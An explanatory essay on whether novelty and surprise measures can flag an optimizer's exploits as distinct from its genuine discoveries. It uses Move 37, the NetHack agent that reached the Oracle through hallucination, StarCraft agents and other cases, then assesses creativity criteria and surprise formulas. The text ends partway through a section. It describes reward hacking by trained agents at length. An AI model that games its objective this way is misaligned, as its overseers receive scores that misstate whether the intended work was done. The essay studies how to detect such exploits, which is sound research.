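# Can novelty and surprise metrics tell an optimizer's exploits from its discoveries?

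## What are exploits and discoveries, and why try to measure surprise?

An optimizer is any process that searches for behaviours or designs with a high score. Evolutionary algorithms do this by copying candidate designs with small random changes and keeping the copies that score best. Reinforcement learning does it by having a program (the "agent") try actions in an environment, then making the actions that earned reward more likely. An AI agent that keeps rewriting code until a benchmark number goes up is also an optimizer. The score an optimizer receives is its *implemented objective*, and the *intended purpose* is what the designer wanted that score to stand for.

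Even in very small tasks, an optimizer can earn reward without doing what its designers intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

That is an *exploit*, a result that scores high on the implemented objective through a flaw but fails the intended purpose. (Researchers also say "specification gaming" or "reward hacking".) A *discovery* is an unexpected result that scores high and also serves the intended purpose. Because both score high, telling them apart requires knowing the purpose, which often exists only in the designer's head. The same behaviour can also change class when the purpose changes. Krakovna and colleagues point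 out that a researcher who only wants to know how well an algorithm maximizes a score has no reason to mind the flipped block, and may take it as a good sign. Someone who wants blocks stacked would consider it a failure.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who held 18 world titles. *From games to biology and beyond*, by DeepMind's head, Hassabis (2026), describes how the program learned. It first learned a model of plausible moves from human experts' games, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, and training reinforced the strategies that won. During a match, it searched ahead along the most promising lines and picked the move most likely to win.

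On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally against an opposing one, on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn early to play this move on the third or fourth line. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalling that players suspected the operator had made a mistake. It also includes a new account from Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office. The colleague explaining the match there stopped talking for a moment, and everyone spent the next hour or two guessing at AlphaGo's plan. According to a Go player in the forum thread *What was so great about Move 37*, the television commentator Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, set the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it to where he assumed it belonged.

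AlphaGo won the game. Just after the match, Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. Hassabis calls the move decisive, because a hundred or so moves later the stone stood exactly where AlphaGo needed it. The main developer of KataGo, a later Go program, disagrees in the forum thread, saying that today's stronger programs give the position nearly the same value before and after the move, and that other moves were about as good. The engine analysis is the better evidence, and it weakens the claim that the move was decisive. The move was still a discovery, because it was sound and the experts had not expected it. Training rewarded winning at Go, which was also what DeepMind wanted, so a move that helped the score also served DeepMind's purpose. Human players have since adopted the idea.

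The KataGo developer adds that a recent version of the network, before any search, gives the move a probability of about 25%. Expectations about the move have changed since it was played in 2016.

Move 37 looked like a mistake but was sound. Later in the match, AlphaGo made a real mistake. In the fourth game, Lee played a move 78 with the same 1-in-10,000 odds as Move 37, AlphaGo replied with an error at move 79, and Lee went on to win. Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), a running record of the games, reports that AlphaGo made another apparent error early in the fifth game, and leaves open whether it was a mistake or a creative new idea.

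### The hallucinated Oracle

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that displays its world as text, with a letter or symbol for each creature. One standard test for learning agents, the Oracle task, gives a reward when the agent stands beside the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. An untrained agent almost never gets there, so it receives almost no reward to learn from. Before 2023, no system had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations.

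Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, added a second source of reward. They showed a language model, Llama 2, pairs of the short messages that the game prints ("The door opens", "It's solid stone") and asked which of the two it preferred. From the answers they trained a function that scores messages, *r*<sub>int</sub>, and they gave the agent a weighted sum of that score and the task's own reward *r*:

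*r*<sub>effective</sub> = α₁ *r*<sub>int</sub> + α₂ *r*

For the Oracle task, α₁ was 0.1 and α₂ was 10. A message also earned less each time it recurred within a game, which encouraged the agent to seek a variety of messages. The message reward looked harmless and even helpful, because an agent trained on it alone killed more monsters, stayed alive longer and got a higher game score than agents trained on the game score itself.

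With both rewards together, success on the Oracle task rose from zero to about 30%, according to the original paper. Dharna and colleagues, who retell the case, give 40%. When the researchers looked at what the successful agents were doing, they found that the agents almost never left the first level. D'Oro's *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* (2023), an account for a general audience, explains that the task's test for success checks only whether the Oracle's symbol occupies a cell near the agent's. The agent had learned to make that symbol appear.

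1. It stays alive on the first level, often for thousands of turns, until a monster called a yellow mold turns up.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, which is hallucinogenic. From then on the game draws monsters as randomly chosen other characters.
3. It lets some monster come close and, against its usual habit, does not attack.
4. It presses "Enter" over and over. Each press changes the monster's hallucinated appearance, but no game time passes, so the monster cannot strike.
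5. Sooner or later the monster looks like the Oracle, and the game records a success.

The fourth step was discovered only after a reader who knew NetHack objected that the numbers made no sense. With about 385 kinds of monster to hallucinate, the agent would need to spend about 137 turns beside a hostile creature to have a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle, and a beginner's character would not survive that long. One of the two lead authors then re-examined the agent's behaviour and found the "Enter" trick.

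The task's designers wanted an agent that could fight its way down to the Oracle, so this is an exploit, though a very accomplished one. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the prompt to Llama 2, keeping almost the same meaning, the resulting agent found the intended solution and went down the dungeon to the real Oracle. When they kept the original prompt but counted success only if the agent was not hallucinating, it still succeeded, but less often.

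### One process, two kinds of result

Experts did not foresee Move 37 or the yellow mold. Both results came from systems that had gone beyond anything earlier programs had managed. Both systems used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever raises reward, regardless of whether the reward came in the approved way. Dharna and colleagues conclude that the same optimization process drives both breakthroughs and exploits. Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 at one end of a spectrum and the flipped Lego block at the other, and say there is no objective way to distinguish them.

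Some results fall between exploits and discoveries. A reinforcement-learning controller for a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, held its plasma stable for two seconds, which the reactor's physicists had thought impossible. It partly used coils meant for another job, and the mechanical strain was so bad that the physicists asked the team never to use the method again. The controller had found a new control strategy, but it had also broken the requirement not to damage the machine, which was so obvious that nobody had written it down. Designers rarely write down every requirement that "the intended purpose" covers.

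Researchers long shared such stories by word of mouth. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) was the first written collection. A call to mailing lists on digital evolution drew 90 submissions, and the paper published 32 anecdotes under four headings. Under two of them, misspecified fitness functions and unintended debugging, evolution had found a flaw in the scoring or a bug in the code. The other two cover solutions that went beyond what the experimenters had thought possible and solutions that resembled those of living things. These headings roughly separate exploits from discoveries, but people sorted the anecdotes afterwards, knowing what each experiment had been for.

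The sequel, *AI Finds A Way*, appeared in August 2026. Its 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented, extend the record to reinforcement learning, language models and automated science. Because language models have learned so much about human intentions, there was some reason to hope that they would exploit less. The paper reports that they instead gave optimizers a richer set of tools for finding exploits, and the NetHack agent is one of its examples.

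Neither collection shows how often a surprising result turns out to be an exploit, because the editors picked surprising stories and people don't submit runs that went as planned. The collections do show that surprising exploits and surprising discoveries are both common, across very different optimizers.

### Why a flag, and why surprise

In most of these stories, somebody found the exploit by looking at what the system did. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments in which agents were trained to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. Rewards rose steadily, and the team thought training was on course. When they watched the play, they saw that the agents had learned to walk their units out of the zone that the training program controlled, where the game's built-in AI took over the fighting.

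Optimizers can produce far more results than people can inspect. No team can watch the hundreds of thousands of games that AlphaGo played against itself, and an evolutionary run or a fleet of coding agents presents the same difficulty. It would help to have a score that a program can compute for every result, so that people need to examine only the few that rank highest. Surprise is a natural candidate for that score, because there is less reason to examine a result that everyone predicted.

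However, a discovery is unexpected by definition, while an exploit need not be. In 2016, an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners astonished researchers by ignoring the race and circling a lagoon, where it hit the same three targets each time they reappeared and scored 20% above the human average. Anyone who has read about that agent now half expects similar exploits. A flag tuned to an experienced person's expectations could therefore miss a familiar exploit.

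### Novelty, surprise and value

The vocabulary for such flags comes largely from the study of creativity. In *The Creative Mind* (1990, second edition 2004), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden describes creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. She distinguishes ideas that are new only to the person who has them from ideas that are new in all of history.

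Novelty, as a program can measure it, is distance from items already known. Surprise is a mismatch between what happens and what a person expected or a model predicted. AlphaGo's Move 37 was surprising without being very novel. It was a shoulder hit, a standard shape, played one line further from the edge than usual. That is a small step by most measures of distance, yet it stunned the professionals. Something can also score as novel without surprising people much. An agent learning to play *Pokémon Red* earned a reward for every screen that differed enough from the screens it had stored. It settled in a corner of the first town, where moving flowers, water and passers-by kept producing new screens. Those screens were novel by that measure, but no human player would have found the spot surprising for long.

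Lehman and colleagues use a shorter definition of creativity, in which a creative result is original and effective. They treat surprise separately, as the experimenter's subjective experience of an outcome that differs significantly from expectations. This leaves open whose expectations a program should use when no experimenter is present, and how to express those expectations as a number.

Value is the awkward one of Boden's three elements, because it depends on the judge or formula used to rate how good the item is. Under the implemented objective, the hallucinated Oracle is as valuable as a real one, and the agent that found it counts as creative on all three elements. But a person who knows what the task was for would see almost no value in it. An optimizer supplies the objective's rating with every result, but a reviewer needs the person's judgment.

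A measure might be used to judge whether a result is unusual, or whether it is an exploit or a discovery. Judging whether it is unusual requires a record of past results or a model of what was likely, and a computer can hold both. Telling an exploit from a discovery requires something that stands in for the intended purpose. Google's figure of 1 in 10,000 measures how unusual Move 37 was. The same figure applied to Lee's winning move two games later, and it would have applied to Move 37 even if that move had lost the game. The NetHack agent's unheard-of success rate was a good reason to look, but it could equally have come from an agent that had learned to reach the Oracle, and it took watching the agent play to find out which had happened.

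A surprise score could still help indirectly with the second question if exploits tended to be stranger than discoveries, or strange in a recognizably different way. The running examples provide little evidence of either, because the discovery looked like a mistake and the exploit looked at first like a success.

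## Where does an exploit score on Ritchie's creativity criteria?

Graeme Ritchie's *Assessing Creativity* (2001) proposed 14 formal criteria for judging whether a program, such as one that writes poems or jokes, has done anything creative. He revised them and added four more in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (2007). The criteria combine how unusual a program's results are with how good they are. An exploit is often unusual and also very good by the implemented objective, so it is among the results that earn the most credit for creativity. It loses that credit only if someone rates it by the intended purpose.

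### How the framework works

Ritchie starts from the *basic items*, meaning everything of the right data type that a program could output. For a joke generator, these are strings of words and punctuation, most of which are not jokes. Each basic item *x* has two ratings between 0 and 1, which normally come from human judges. Its typicality, typ(*x*), is how far it counts as a normal member of the intended class, and its value, val(*x*), is how good it is. When researchers tested JAPE, a program that makes punning riddles (a monkey crossed with a peach is an "ape-ricot"), they asked children whether each output was a joke (typicality) and how funny it was (value).

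The framework also uses two sets of items. The *result set*, R, contains what the program produced in one or more runs. The *inspiring set*, I, contains the known examples that guided the program's construction, such as the poems its designer had in mind or the melodies in its database.

Ritchie gives neither novelty nor surprise its own rating. An item can be novel because it has low typicality or because it lies outside the inspiring set. Ritchie treats the audience's expectations as part of typicality, arguing that what people expect of a genre is roughly what they consider typical of it.

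Three thresholds turn the ratings into categories. An item is typical if its typicality is at least α, untypical if its typicality is at most β, and good if its value is at least γ. T<sub>0,β</sub>(R) then stands for the untypical results, and V<sub>γ,1</sub>(R) for the good ones. The 18 criteria are averages and proportions built from these sets, and Ritchie sorts them into groups:

| Group | Criteria | Quantity |
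|---|---|---|
| Basic success | 1, 2, 9 | Average typicality; typical share of the results; share of the inspiring set that the program reproduces |
| Unrestrained quality | 3, 4 | Average value; good share of the results |
| Conventional skill | 5 | Good share of the typical results |
| Unconventional skill | 6, 7, 8a | Untypical but good results, as a share of three different totals |
| Avoiding replication | 10a | Share of results outside the inspiring set |
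| Basic success, new results only | 11, 13, 15 | Typicality of results outside the inspiring set |
| Unrestrained quality, new results only | 12, 14, 16 | Value of results outside the inspiring set |
| Conventional skill, new results only | 17 | Typical and good share of the new results |
| Unconventional skill, new results only | 18 | Untypical but good share of the new results |

Exploits and discoveries both belong under unconventional skill, which has four formulas:

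Criterion 6 = |V<sub>γ,1</sub>(R) ∩ T<sub>0,β</sub>(R)| / |R|

Criterion 7 = |V<sub>γ,1</sub>(R) ∩ T<sub>0,β</sub>(R)| / |T<sub>0,β</sub>(R)|

Criterion 8a = |V<sub>γ,1</sub>(R) ∩ T<sub>0,β</sub>(R)| / |V<sub>γ,1</sub>(R)|

Criterion 18 = |V<sub>γ,1</sub>(R − I) ∩ T<sub>0,β</sub>(R − I)| / |R − I|

Criteria 6, 7 and 8a have the same numerator, the number of results that are both untypical and good. Criterion 6 divides it by the number of all results, criterion 7 by the number of untypical results, and criterion 8a by the number of good results. Criterion 18 is criterion 6 restricted to results outside the inspiring set. Ritchie notes that people sometimes regard results that are new, untypical and good as the most creative of all.

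Ritchie originally stated each criterion as a test that a program passes if the number exceeds a further threshold, θ. The researchers who applied the criteria just reported the numbers, and he came to think this might be better.

### From poems to optimizers

Ritchie wrote his criteria with poems, stories, pictures and jokes in mind. Each belongs to a class of artefacts that existed in a culture before anyone wrote the program. Such a class is enormous and has blurred boundaries, and people can rate the quality of its members, usually subjectively. He contrasts these artefacts with the solutions to equations or the output of a compiler. The behaviours of a robot arm or a game-playing agent fit his description only partly. There are enormously many of them and people can judge them, but a task like block-stacking is not an established genre in any culture. An optimizer's results also have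 exact scores, which poems do not. Applying the criteria to optimizers therefore extends what he proposed.

He also leaves out the program's inner workings. He argues that people usually judge a painting without access to the painter's thoughts, and that including particular mechanisms in the definition would make it circular to ask which mechanisms lead to creativity. Boden disagrees and wants to examine the process as well. The question matters in practice for exploits because the process often reveals them. In the NetHack agent's game, the hallucination is visible only in the turns before the final screen.

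If an artist invents a method and has technicians carry it out, Ritchie suggests rating the method as an abstract artefact. For an optimizer, the equivalent is to rate the whole recorded behaviour, not just the end state. The framework does not require this, so anyone who uses it on an agent has to decide what the "item" is before asking for ratings.

### A run with ten exploits and two discoveries

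Suppose an optimizer produces 100 behaviours, and a panel considers 80 typical and 20 untypical. Of the untypical behaviours, 12 score above γ on the implemented objective, and of these, ten are exploits and two are discoveries. Of the typical behaviours, 28 also score above γ and do what the designer wanted. Twenty of the typical behaviours repeat solutions from the inspiring set, so the other 80 behaviours are new.

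| Criterion | Value from the implemented objective | Value from the intended purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28/80 = 0.35 | 28/80 = 0.35 |
| 6 | 12/100 = 0.12 | 2/100 = 0.02 |
| 7 | 12/20 = 0.60 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| 8a | 12/40 = 0.30 | 2/30 = 0.07 |
| 18 | 12/80 = 0.15 | 2/80 = 0.025 |

Of the optimizer's untypical outputs, 60% succeed when value is rated against the implemented objective, but only 10% do when it is rated against the intended purpose. The first rating therefore makes the optimizer seem talented at unconventional work. Criterion 5 is the same in both columns because all the exploits in this example are untypical, so the error affects only the criteria meant to reward originality.

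Every number in the middle column would be the same if the run had contained ten discoveries and two exploits. The criteria still narrow the search, because once the typicality ratings exist, a program can list the 12 untypical high scorers without any information about the purpose. A person can then look at those 12 behaviours instead of all 100.

### Who supplies the value rating?

Changing the value rating has had a similar effect on real data. Dupond is a program that paraphrases sentences by replacing words with synonyms or more general terms. In a 2005 study that Ritchie reviews, Pereira and colleagues asked people to compare its sentences with the human originals, then calculated the criteria with two alternative value ratings, one for whether the new sentence kept the meaning and one for whether it was easier to understand. Each rating was valid for a different purpose. Criterion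 7 reflects the apparent success of the program's unusual sentences. For the version of Dupond that chose synonyms with few senses, it was 0.545 with the first rating and 0.045 with the second, even though the sentences and their typicality ratings were identical.

The same researchers evaluated Divago, which is much closer to an optimizer. Divago blends known concepts, such as a horse and a bird, into new ones. It uses a genetic algorithm to search for a blend that meets a preset goal, such as something that flies and is a means of transport. Pereira and colleagues calculated the ratings instead of asking people for them. They measured typicality by how close a blend was to the concepts in Divago's own knowledge base, and value by how well it met the goal, which was the same measure that had guided the search.

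On a task of inventing creatures, all of Divago's results counted as good (average value was 1.0). Two thirds of them were also untypical (criterion 6 was 0.667), and criterion 7 was 1.0, its maximum. On horse–bird blends, criteria 6 and 7 were 0.364 and 0.5. Nobody reported that Divago had exploited its goal measure, but the perfect scores would be the same if it had, because a successful search raises the goal measure for whatever it returns.

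Ritchie objects that these choices changed what the criteria mean. Once a program can calculate success exactly, he writes, the task is more like making timetables or designing chips than writing poems, and it isn't obvious that such elaborate criteria suit it. He also objects to calculating typicality from closeness to the knowledge base, which had been separate from membership of an independently defined class. Like Divago, every optimizer that supplies its own value rating is open to the objection about calculating success.

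*The Effect of Input Knowledge on Creativity* (Colton, Pease and Ritchie, 2001) gives a reason to take the value rating from something other than the optimizer's score. Colton and colleagues worried about programs that their designers had "fine-tuned" to produce particular impressive results. They borrowed the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that if someone proposes that a rat died from eating poison, the death cannot also serve as the evidence for the poison. Poison in the rat's stomach would be independent evidence. Similarly, a program tailored to produce certain artefacts earns no credit for producing them, and its value needs independent evidence, such as other good artefacts that nobody had aimed for. They were concerned with designers steering a program towards known results, whereas in an exploit the search itself finds the flaw. But the same objection to circular evidence applies,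 because a high score cannot be the evidence that the score measures the right thing.

Even an independent rating depends on who gives it. *Evaluating Computational Creativity*, a survey of the field by Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2018), discusses the difficulties this causes. Van Gogh's paintings and Mendel's work on heredity gained most of their recognized value after the two men died. Philosophers also discuss the terrorist who invents a new and effective form of attack. One response is to deny that destructive acts are ever creative, and another is to call them valuable if they serve the goals of the person who carries them out. By the second standard, the value of the flipped Lego block depends on what the researcher wanted from the robot arm. Lamb and colleagues advise evaluators to specify who a system's products should be valuable to.

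They also describe Cropley and Cropley's scheme for engineering, which applies its criteria in a fixed order. A product must first solve its intended problem, and its novelty counts only if it does. An exploit fails at the first step, so it gets no credit for originality. This ordering suits optimizers better than a set of ratios does, but it depends on someone checking effectiveness against the real problem.

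One of Ritchie's suggested extensions to the framework comes close to such a check. Some programs rate their own output, and he proposes measuring how well those ratings correlate with outside ratings, since a creative program should be able to identify its good outputs. An optimizer's implemented objective is such a self-rating. In the invented run, the self-rating and the outside rating agree on all 28 typical high scorers but on only two of the 12 untypical ones. That disagreement is direct evidence of exploits, but finding it requires outside ratings.

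### How stable are the numbers?

The first published application of the criteria was to WASP, a program by Gervás that writes Spanish verse. Its inspiring set was a single 16th-century sonnet, from which it took line lengths, stress patterns and much of its vocabulary. Gervás ran it 12 times from each of 14 starting points, producing 168 stanzas. Volunteers scored each stanza for syntax and aesthetic quality. Gervás used the aesthetic score as the value rating, and a weighted combination of the syntax score and the number of completed lines as the typicality rating.

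Ritchie reports that WASP's stanzas averaged 0.71 for typicality and 0.47 for value. The other figures depended heavily on the thresholds, which nobody had a principled way to choose. With every threshold at 0.7, criterion 7, the share of untypical stanzas that were good, was 0.12. It was zero with every threshold at 0.5, and 0.45 when the typicality thresholds stayed at 0.7 and the value threshold dropped to 0.3.

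The weights mattered too, since changing only those for syntax and line count raised the ratio of good untypical stanzas to good typical ones from 0.05 to 0.52.

Ritchie suggests setting the thresholds from ratings of human work. Haenen and Rauchas had done something like this in 2006 for a program that composes melodies. One of their two value thresholds was 3.87 out of 5, the average rating their judges gave to human compositions. One could likewise set an optimizer's threshold from the scores of trusted human performances. This would make the threshold less arbitrary, but it would not keep out exploits such as that of the CoastRunners boat, which outscored the average human player.

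WASP also exposed a weakness in how the criteria treat novelty. No stanza was identical to anything in the inspiring set, so every result counted as new, and criteria 11 to 14 gave the same values as criteria 1 to 4. A near-copy counts as new just as a wholly original poem does. The same would happen with a robot arm, because its exact movements almost never recur. Ritchie proposes replacing the inspiring set with a neighbourhood that contains everything within some distance *d* of a known example. This requires choosing *d* and a way to measure distance between behaviours.

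### RASTER, and what passing the criteria means

In *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*, Ventura asked whether a plainly uncreative program could satisfy the criteria. His imaginary program, RASTER, is meant to make recognizable black-and-white pictures. It fills a grid of 450 by 350 pixels at random, converts a random picture from the web to black and white, and measures the difference between the two. If the difference is small enough, RASTER outputs its grid; otherwise it starts again. It would take an extremely long time to produce a picture, but any picture it produced would be recognizable.

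Ventura uses recognizability as both the typicality rating and the value rating, and he gives RASTER no inspiring set. As a result, most of the criteria are undefined, duplicate one another, or are zero by construction. RASTER satisfies the three that remain (criteria 3, 4 and 10). A second version, iRASTER, has an inspiring set of pictures and makes new candidates by mutating and recombining them. It satisfies six of the seven criteria that apply to it.

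Ventura is certain that RASTER is not creative and less certain about iRASTER. He proposes extending the framework to count how many of the criteria a program satisfies and to measure its efficiency, the ratio of finished results to everything generated along the way. Efficiency would not help tell exploits from discoveries, because an optimizer may discard a vast number of candidates on the way to either.

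*Human Competence in Creativity Evaluation* (Lamb, Brown and Clarke, 2015) criticizes the thought experiment for letting RASTER use web pictures to guide its output without counting them as an inspiring set, and for merging the typicality and quality ratings, which makes many criteria inapplicable. The experiment also reveals little about criteria 6, 7, 8a and 18. With a single rating, no picture can be both good and untypical, so both programs score zero on all the measures of unconventional skill. RASTER does show that satisfying every applicable criterion can mean very little, because the evaluator's set-up determines which criteria apply.

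*The longer term value of creativity judgements in computational creativity* (Jordanous, 2016) revisits an evaluation of five real systems presented at a conference in 2011. Two of them could not be scored because their papers included no examples of output. A collage generator satisfied one of eight applicable criteria, a poetry generator one of seven, and an image system called DARCI two of ten. All three satisfied criterion 10a, which requires only that most results lie outside the inspiring set. Jordanous remarks that it is unclear how to combine such results into a verdict. If we use the share of applicable criteria satisfied, these three systems scored between 12.5% and 20%, compared with 100% for the imaginary random program.

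Ritchie never intended this use. He offers his criteria as a repertoire from which an evaluator selects, because some reward typicality and others reward its absence, and no program could excel at all of them. He complains that the people who applied them treated them as a checklist on which a creative program should do well throughout. He also acknowledges that the framework cannot distinguish random generation from any other method, and suggests random output as a baseline. This answers the RASTER objection fairly well, since an evaluator interested in originality should choose the criteria for unconventional skill, and RASTER fails those. But exploits inflate scores on those same criteria, so choosing well from the repertoire protects against random programs but not against exploits.

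According to the survey by Lamb and colleagues, the model had fallen out of favour by 2018, partly because it requires people to rate many outputs and its results are abstract and hard to act on.

### Can typicality ratings reject an exploit?

So far the exploits have counted as untypical members of the intended class. The framework has its best chance of telling them from discoveries if human raters would not accept them as members at all. Ritchie introduced typicality for a similar reason, because poetry programs often produced text that nobody would call a poem, and it makes no sense to call such text an original poem. A rater who sees the flipped Lego block could reasonably give it a typicality of 0, because no blocks were stacked.

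A reviewer could then require high typicality and use criteria 5 and 17, which count only results that are both typical and good. That would exclude the flipped block, but also any discovery that departs far from normal practice, which is the kind the reviewer was hoping to find.

Ritchie's criteria for untypical results do not exclude non-members, because T<sub>0,β</sub> includes every item with typicality from zero up to β. A low typicality score can therefore mean two different things. A random string of words scores low as a poem because it is not one, but a poem that breaks the conventions of its time may score equally low even though everyone agrees that it is a poem. Ritchie acknowledges that high novelty may itself cast doubt on an item's typicality.

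Gervás proposed using two thresholds after his work on WASP. Items above the higher one would be typical, items below the lower one untypical, and those in between neither. Ritchie suggests using the higher threshold for α and the lower for β. This avoids calling a stanza untypical when it barely misses being typical. But it doesn't exclude non-members, which lie below both thresholds, and it may increase their share of the untypical group by removing items that are only mildly untypical.

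The notation also allows a different repair: raising the lower limit from 0 to some floor δ and counting only T<sub>δ,β</sub>, the unusual members. Suppose that, in the invented run, raters put eight of the ten exploits below the floor, along with one of the two discoveries because it looks like a blunder, as Move 37 did to professional Go players. Two exploits and one discovery remain, so criterion 6 falls from 0.12 to 0.03 with the implemented objective as the value rating. The list for review is much shorter, but most of it is still exploits and half the discoveries are missing.

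How well a floor would work depends on the raters, and some evidence suggests that their expertise matters a great deal. In their 2015 experiment, Lamb and colleagues had people recruited through a crowdsourcing site rate 30 poems from *Poetry Magazine* and 30 from an online forum for beginners. On a scale from −4 to +4, the beginners' poems averaged 1.23 for typicality and 1.40 for quality, while the professional poems averaged 0.20 and 0.23. The raters were paying attention, since they scored the two groups quite differently, but they preferred the work that experts considered bad.

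Lamb and colleagues suspected that the professional poems were too difficult for untrained readers. When they repeated the test with poems for children, the reversal disappeared, but the ratings still did not separate good poems from bad ones. Lamb and colleagues assumed that professional editors know which poems are better, and rating poems differs from rating an agent's behaviour. Still, their findings are a reason for caution about asking non-experts whether a strange result belongs to the class, because non-experts may well reject sound work they do not understand and accept poor work that looks familiar.

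Exploits can look familiar too. Someone who saw only the end of the NetHack agent's game would see a typical success, and the exploit would then raise criterion 5, the measure of conventional skill. Someone who watched the entire game and knew that the task was to travel to the Oracle would reject it. Raters can exclude an exploit from the class only if they define the class by its purpose. When they give an exploit a low typicality rating for this reason, they have already judged it against the intended purpose and recorded that judgment as typicality instead of value.

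### A score for single results

Most of the criteria describe a whole run, whereas a reviewer needs to know which result to open first. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton offers a formula for individual ideas. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, starts from the requirement that a patentable invention be new, useful and non-obvious, and turns it into a product:

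*C* = *N* × *U* × *S*

*N* is novelty, *U* is utility and *S* is surprise, each between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies them, an idea that scores zero on any one of them scores zero for creativity. Simonton's example is an aeroplane made of cinder blocks, which is highly original but could never fly. Adding the three values instead would give it a good score.

For the *i*-th idea among several that a person might try, he expresses the three factors as probabilities:

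*C*<sub>i</sub> ≈ (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>) *u*<sub>i</sub> (1 − *v*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability of coming up with the idea, *u*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that it survives selection because it is useful, and *v*<sub>i</sub> is how strongly the person expected it to be useful before trying it. An idea is novel if it is improbable, and surprising if it is useful but the person did not expect it to be.

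Suppose an exploit had a 1% chance of arising (*p* = 0.01) and the designer gave it a 5% chance of succeeding (*v* = 0.05). If utility means meeting the implemented objective, then *u* = 1 and *C* = 0.99 × 1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94. If it means serving the intended purpose, then *u* = 0 and *C* = 0. A discovery with the same *p* and *v* scores 0.94 either way. Multiplying by *u* makes the difference as large as it can be, which is an advantage over ratios that blend many results. But only *u* distinguishes the exploit from the discovery, so the formula can tell them apart only as well as the utility rating does.

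Simonton similarly argues that if nobody has any prior reason to expect an idea to work, only testing can show whether it is useful. He takes this as support for the view that human creativity depends on trial and error. An optimizer also works by trial and error, but it tests candidates against the implemented objective, and an exploit has already passed that test. Detecting the exploit requires a test against the intended purpose. Patent examiners similarly do not take the applicant's word that an invention is new, useful and non-obvious.

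The formula also makes surprise depend on the individual. In the 1870s two inventors, Pelton and Hesse, independently designed the same water wheel for the gold mines of California. Hesse saw it as a fairly obvious extension of an earlier device and did not apply for a patent. Pelton had a different starting point and found the design after he happened to notice how water splashed, so it surprised him, and he patented it. The two wheels were equally useful, but by Simonton's formula Pelton's was more creative from its inventor's point of view, because *v* was lower for him.

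## How is surprise computed, and against whose expectations?

Simonton's formula requires a number for how strongly an inventor expected an idea to work. Inventors and designers of optimizers rarely write that number down. A program that flags surprising results has to get its expectations from something it can store, such as a list of earlier results or a model that gives each possible result a probability. Four measures use these stored expectations in different ways: novelty distance, surprisal, Bayesian surprise and randomness deficiency. They often differ on how surprising a result is, and all of them change when the stored expectations change.

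### Distance from earlier results

Novelty search is an evolutionary method that Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested on simulated robots in mazes. It rewards a robot for stopping where other robots have not stopped, and ignores how near the robot came to the goal. As Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis (2017), in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence*, describe it, a robot's novelty is its average distance from its nearest neighbours:

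novelty(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i=1…n</sub> dist(*x*, *μ*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *x* is the new behaviour, and *μ*<sub>1</sub> to *μ*<sub>n</sub> are the *n* behaviours most like it in the current population and an archive of earlier novel results. In the mazes, dist is the straight-line distance between two stopping points, and *n* is usually 15.

The score depends on which features the distance compares. If only the deepest level each NetHack agent reached were recorded, the hallucinating agent's novelty would be close to zero, like that of all the agents that failed on the first level, because it almost never left that level. If only the game's success signal were recorded, the agent would stand out from the failures but look identical to an agent that had met the real Oracle. A record of every key press would distinguish it from both.

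Novelty distance also doesn't depend on what anyone predicted. Yannakakis and Liapis, in *Searching for Surprise*, illustrate this with a game in which players turn over cards and guess the next one. If every card so far has been different, another new card has maximum novelty but isn't surprising, because the players have come to expect new cards. If an old card reappears instead, novelty falls and surprise rises.

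### Surprisal and Move 37

Surprisal measures how improbable a result was according to an expectation model:

surprisal(*x*) = −log *p*(*x*)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. An event with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

Google's model of human play gave Move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so its surprisal was

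−log<sub>2</sub>(1/10,000) ≈ 13.3 bits,

slightly more than that of 13 heads in a row from a fair coin. The recent KataGo network that gives the move a probability of 25% before any search makes it only 2 bits. The board position and the move are the same in both calculations, so the difference of about 11 bits comes entirely from the expectation model.

Only the probability enters the formula, so a blunder with the same odds also scores 13.3 bits.

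Flagging events by their surprisal requires a threshold. Maher, Brady and Fisher, in *Computational Models of Surprise in Evaluating Creative Design*, describe a traffic-forecasting system that marked events as surprising if their probability was below 2%, or a surprisal above about 5.6 bits. They point out that rare events recur, and that many observers find them less surprising each time.

Thresholds are harder to set for long behaviours. If each move in a 200-move game has a probability of one in four, the whole game has a surprisal of 400 bits even though nothing odd happened. A reviewer would have to compare that figure with the average for games of the same length.

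### Bayesian surprise and the Oracle

Surprisal does not depend on whether anyone learned anything from the result. Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, proposed measuring how far the result moves an observer's beliefs. The observer starts with a probability *P*(*M*) for each hypothesis *M* about the world (the *prior*). After some data *D*, Bayes' theorem gives a new probability *P*(*M*|*D*) for each one (the *posterior*). Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define surprise as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

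Bayesian surprise = Σ<sub>M</sub> *P*(*M*|*D*) log [*P*(*M*|*D*) / *P*(*M*)]

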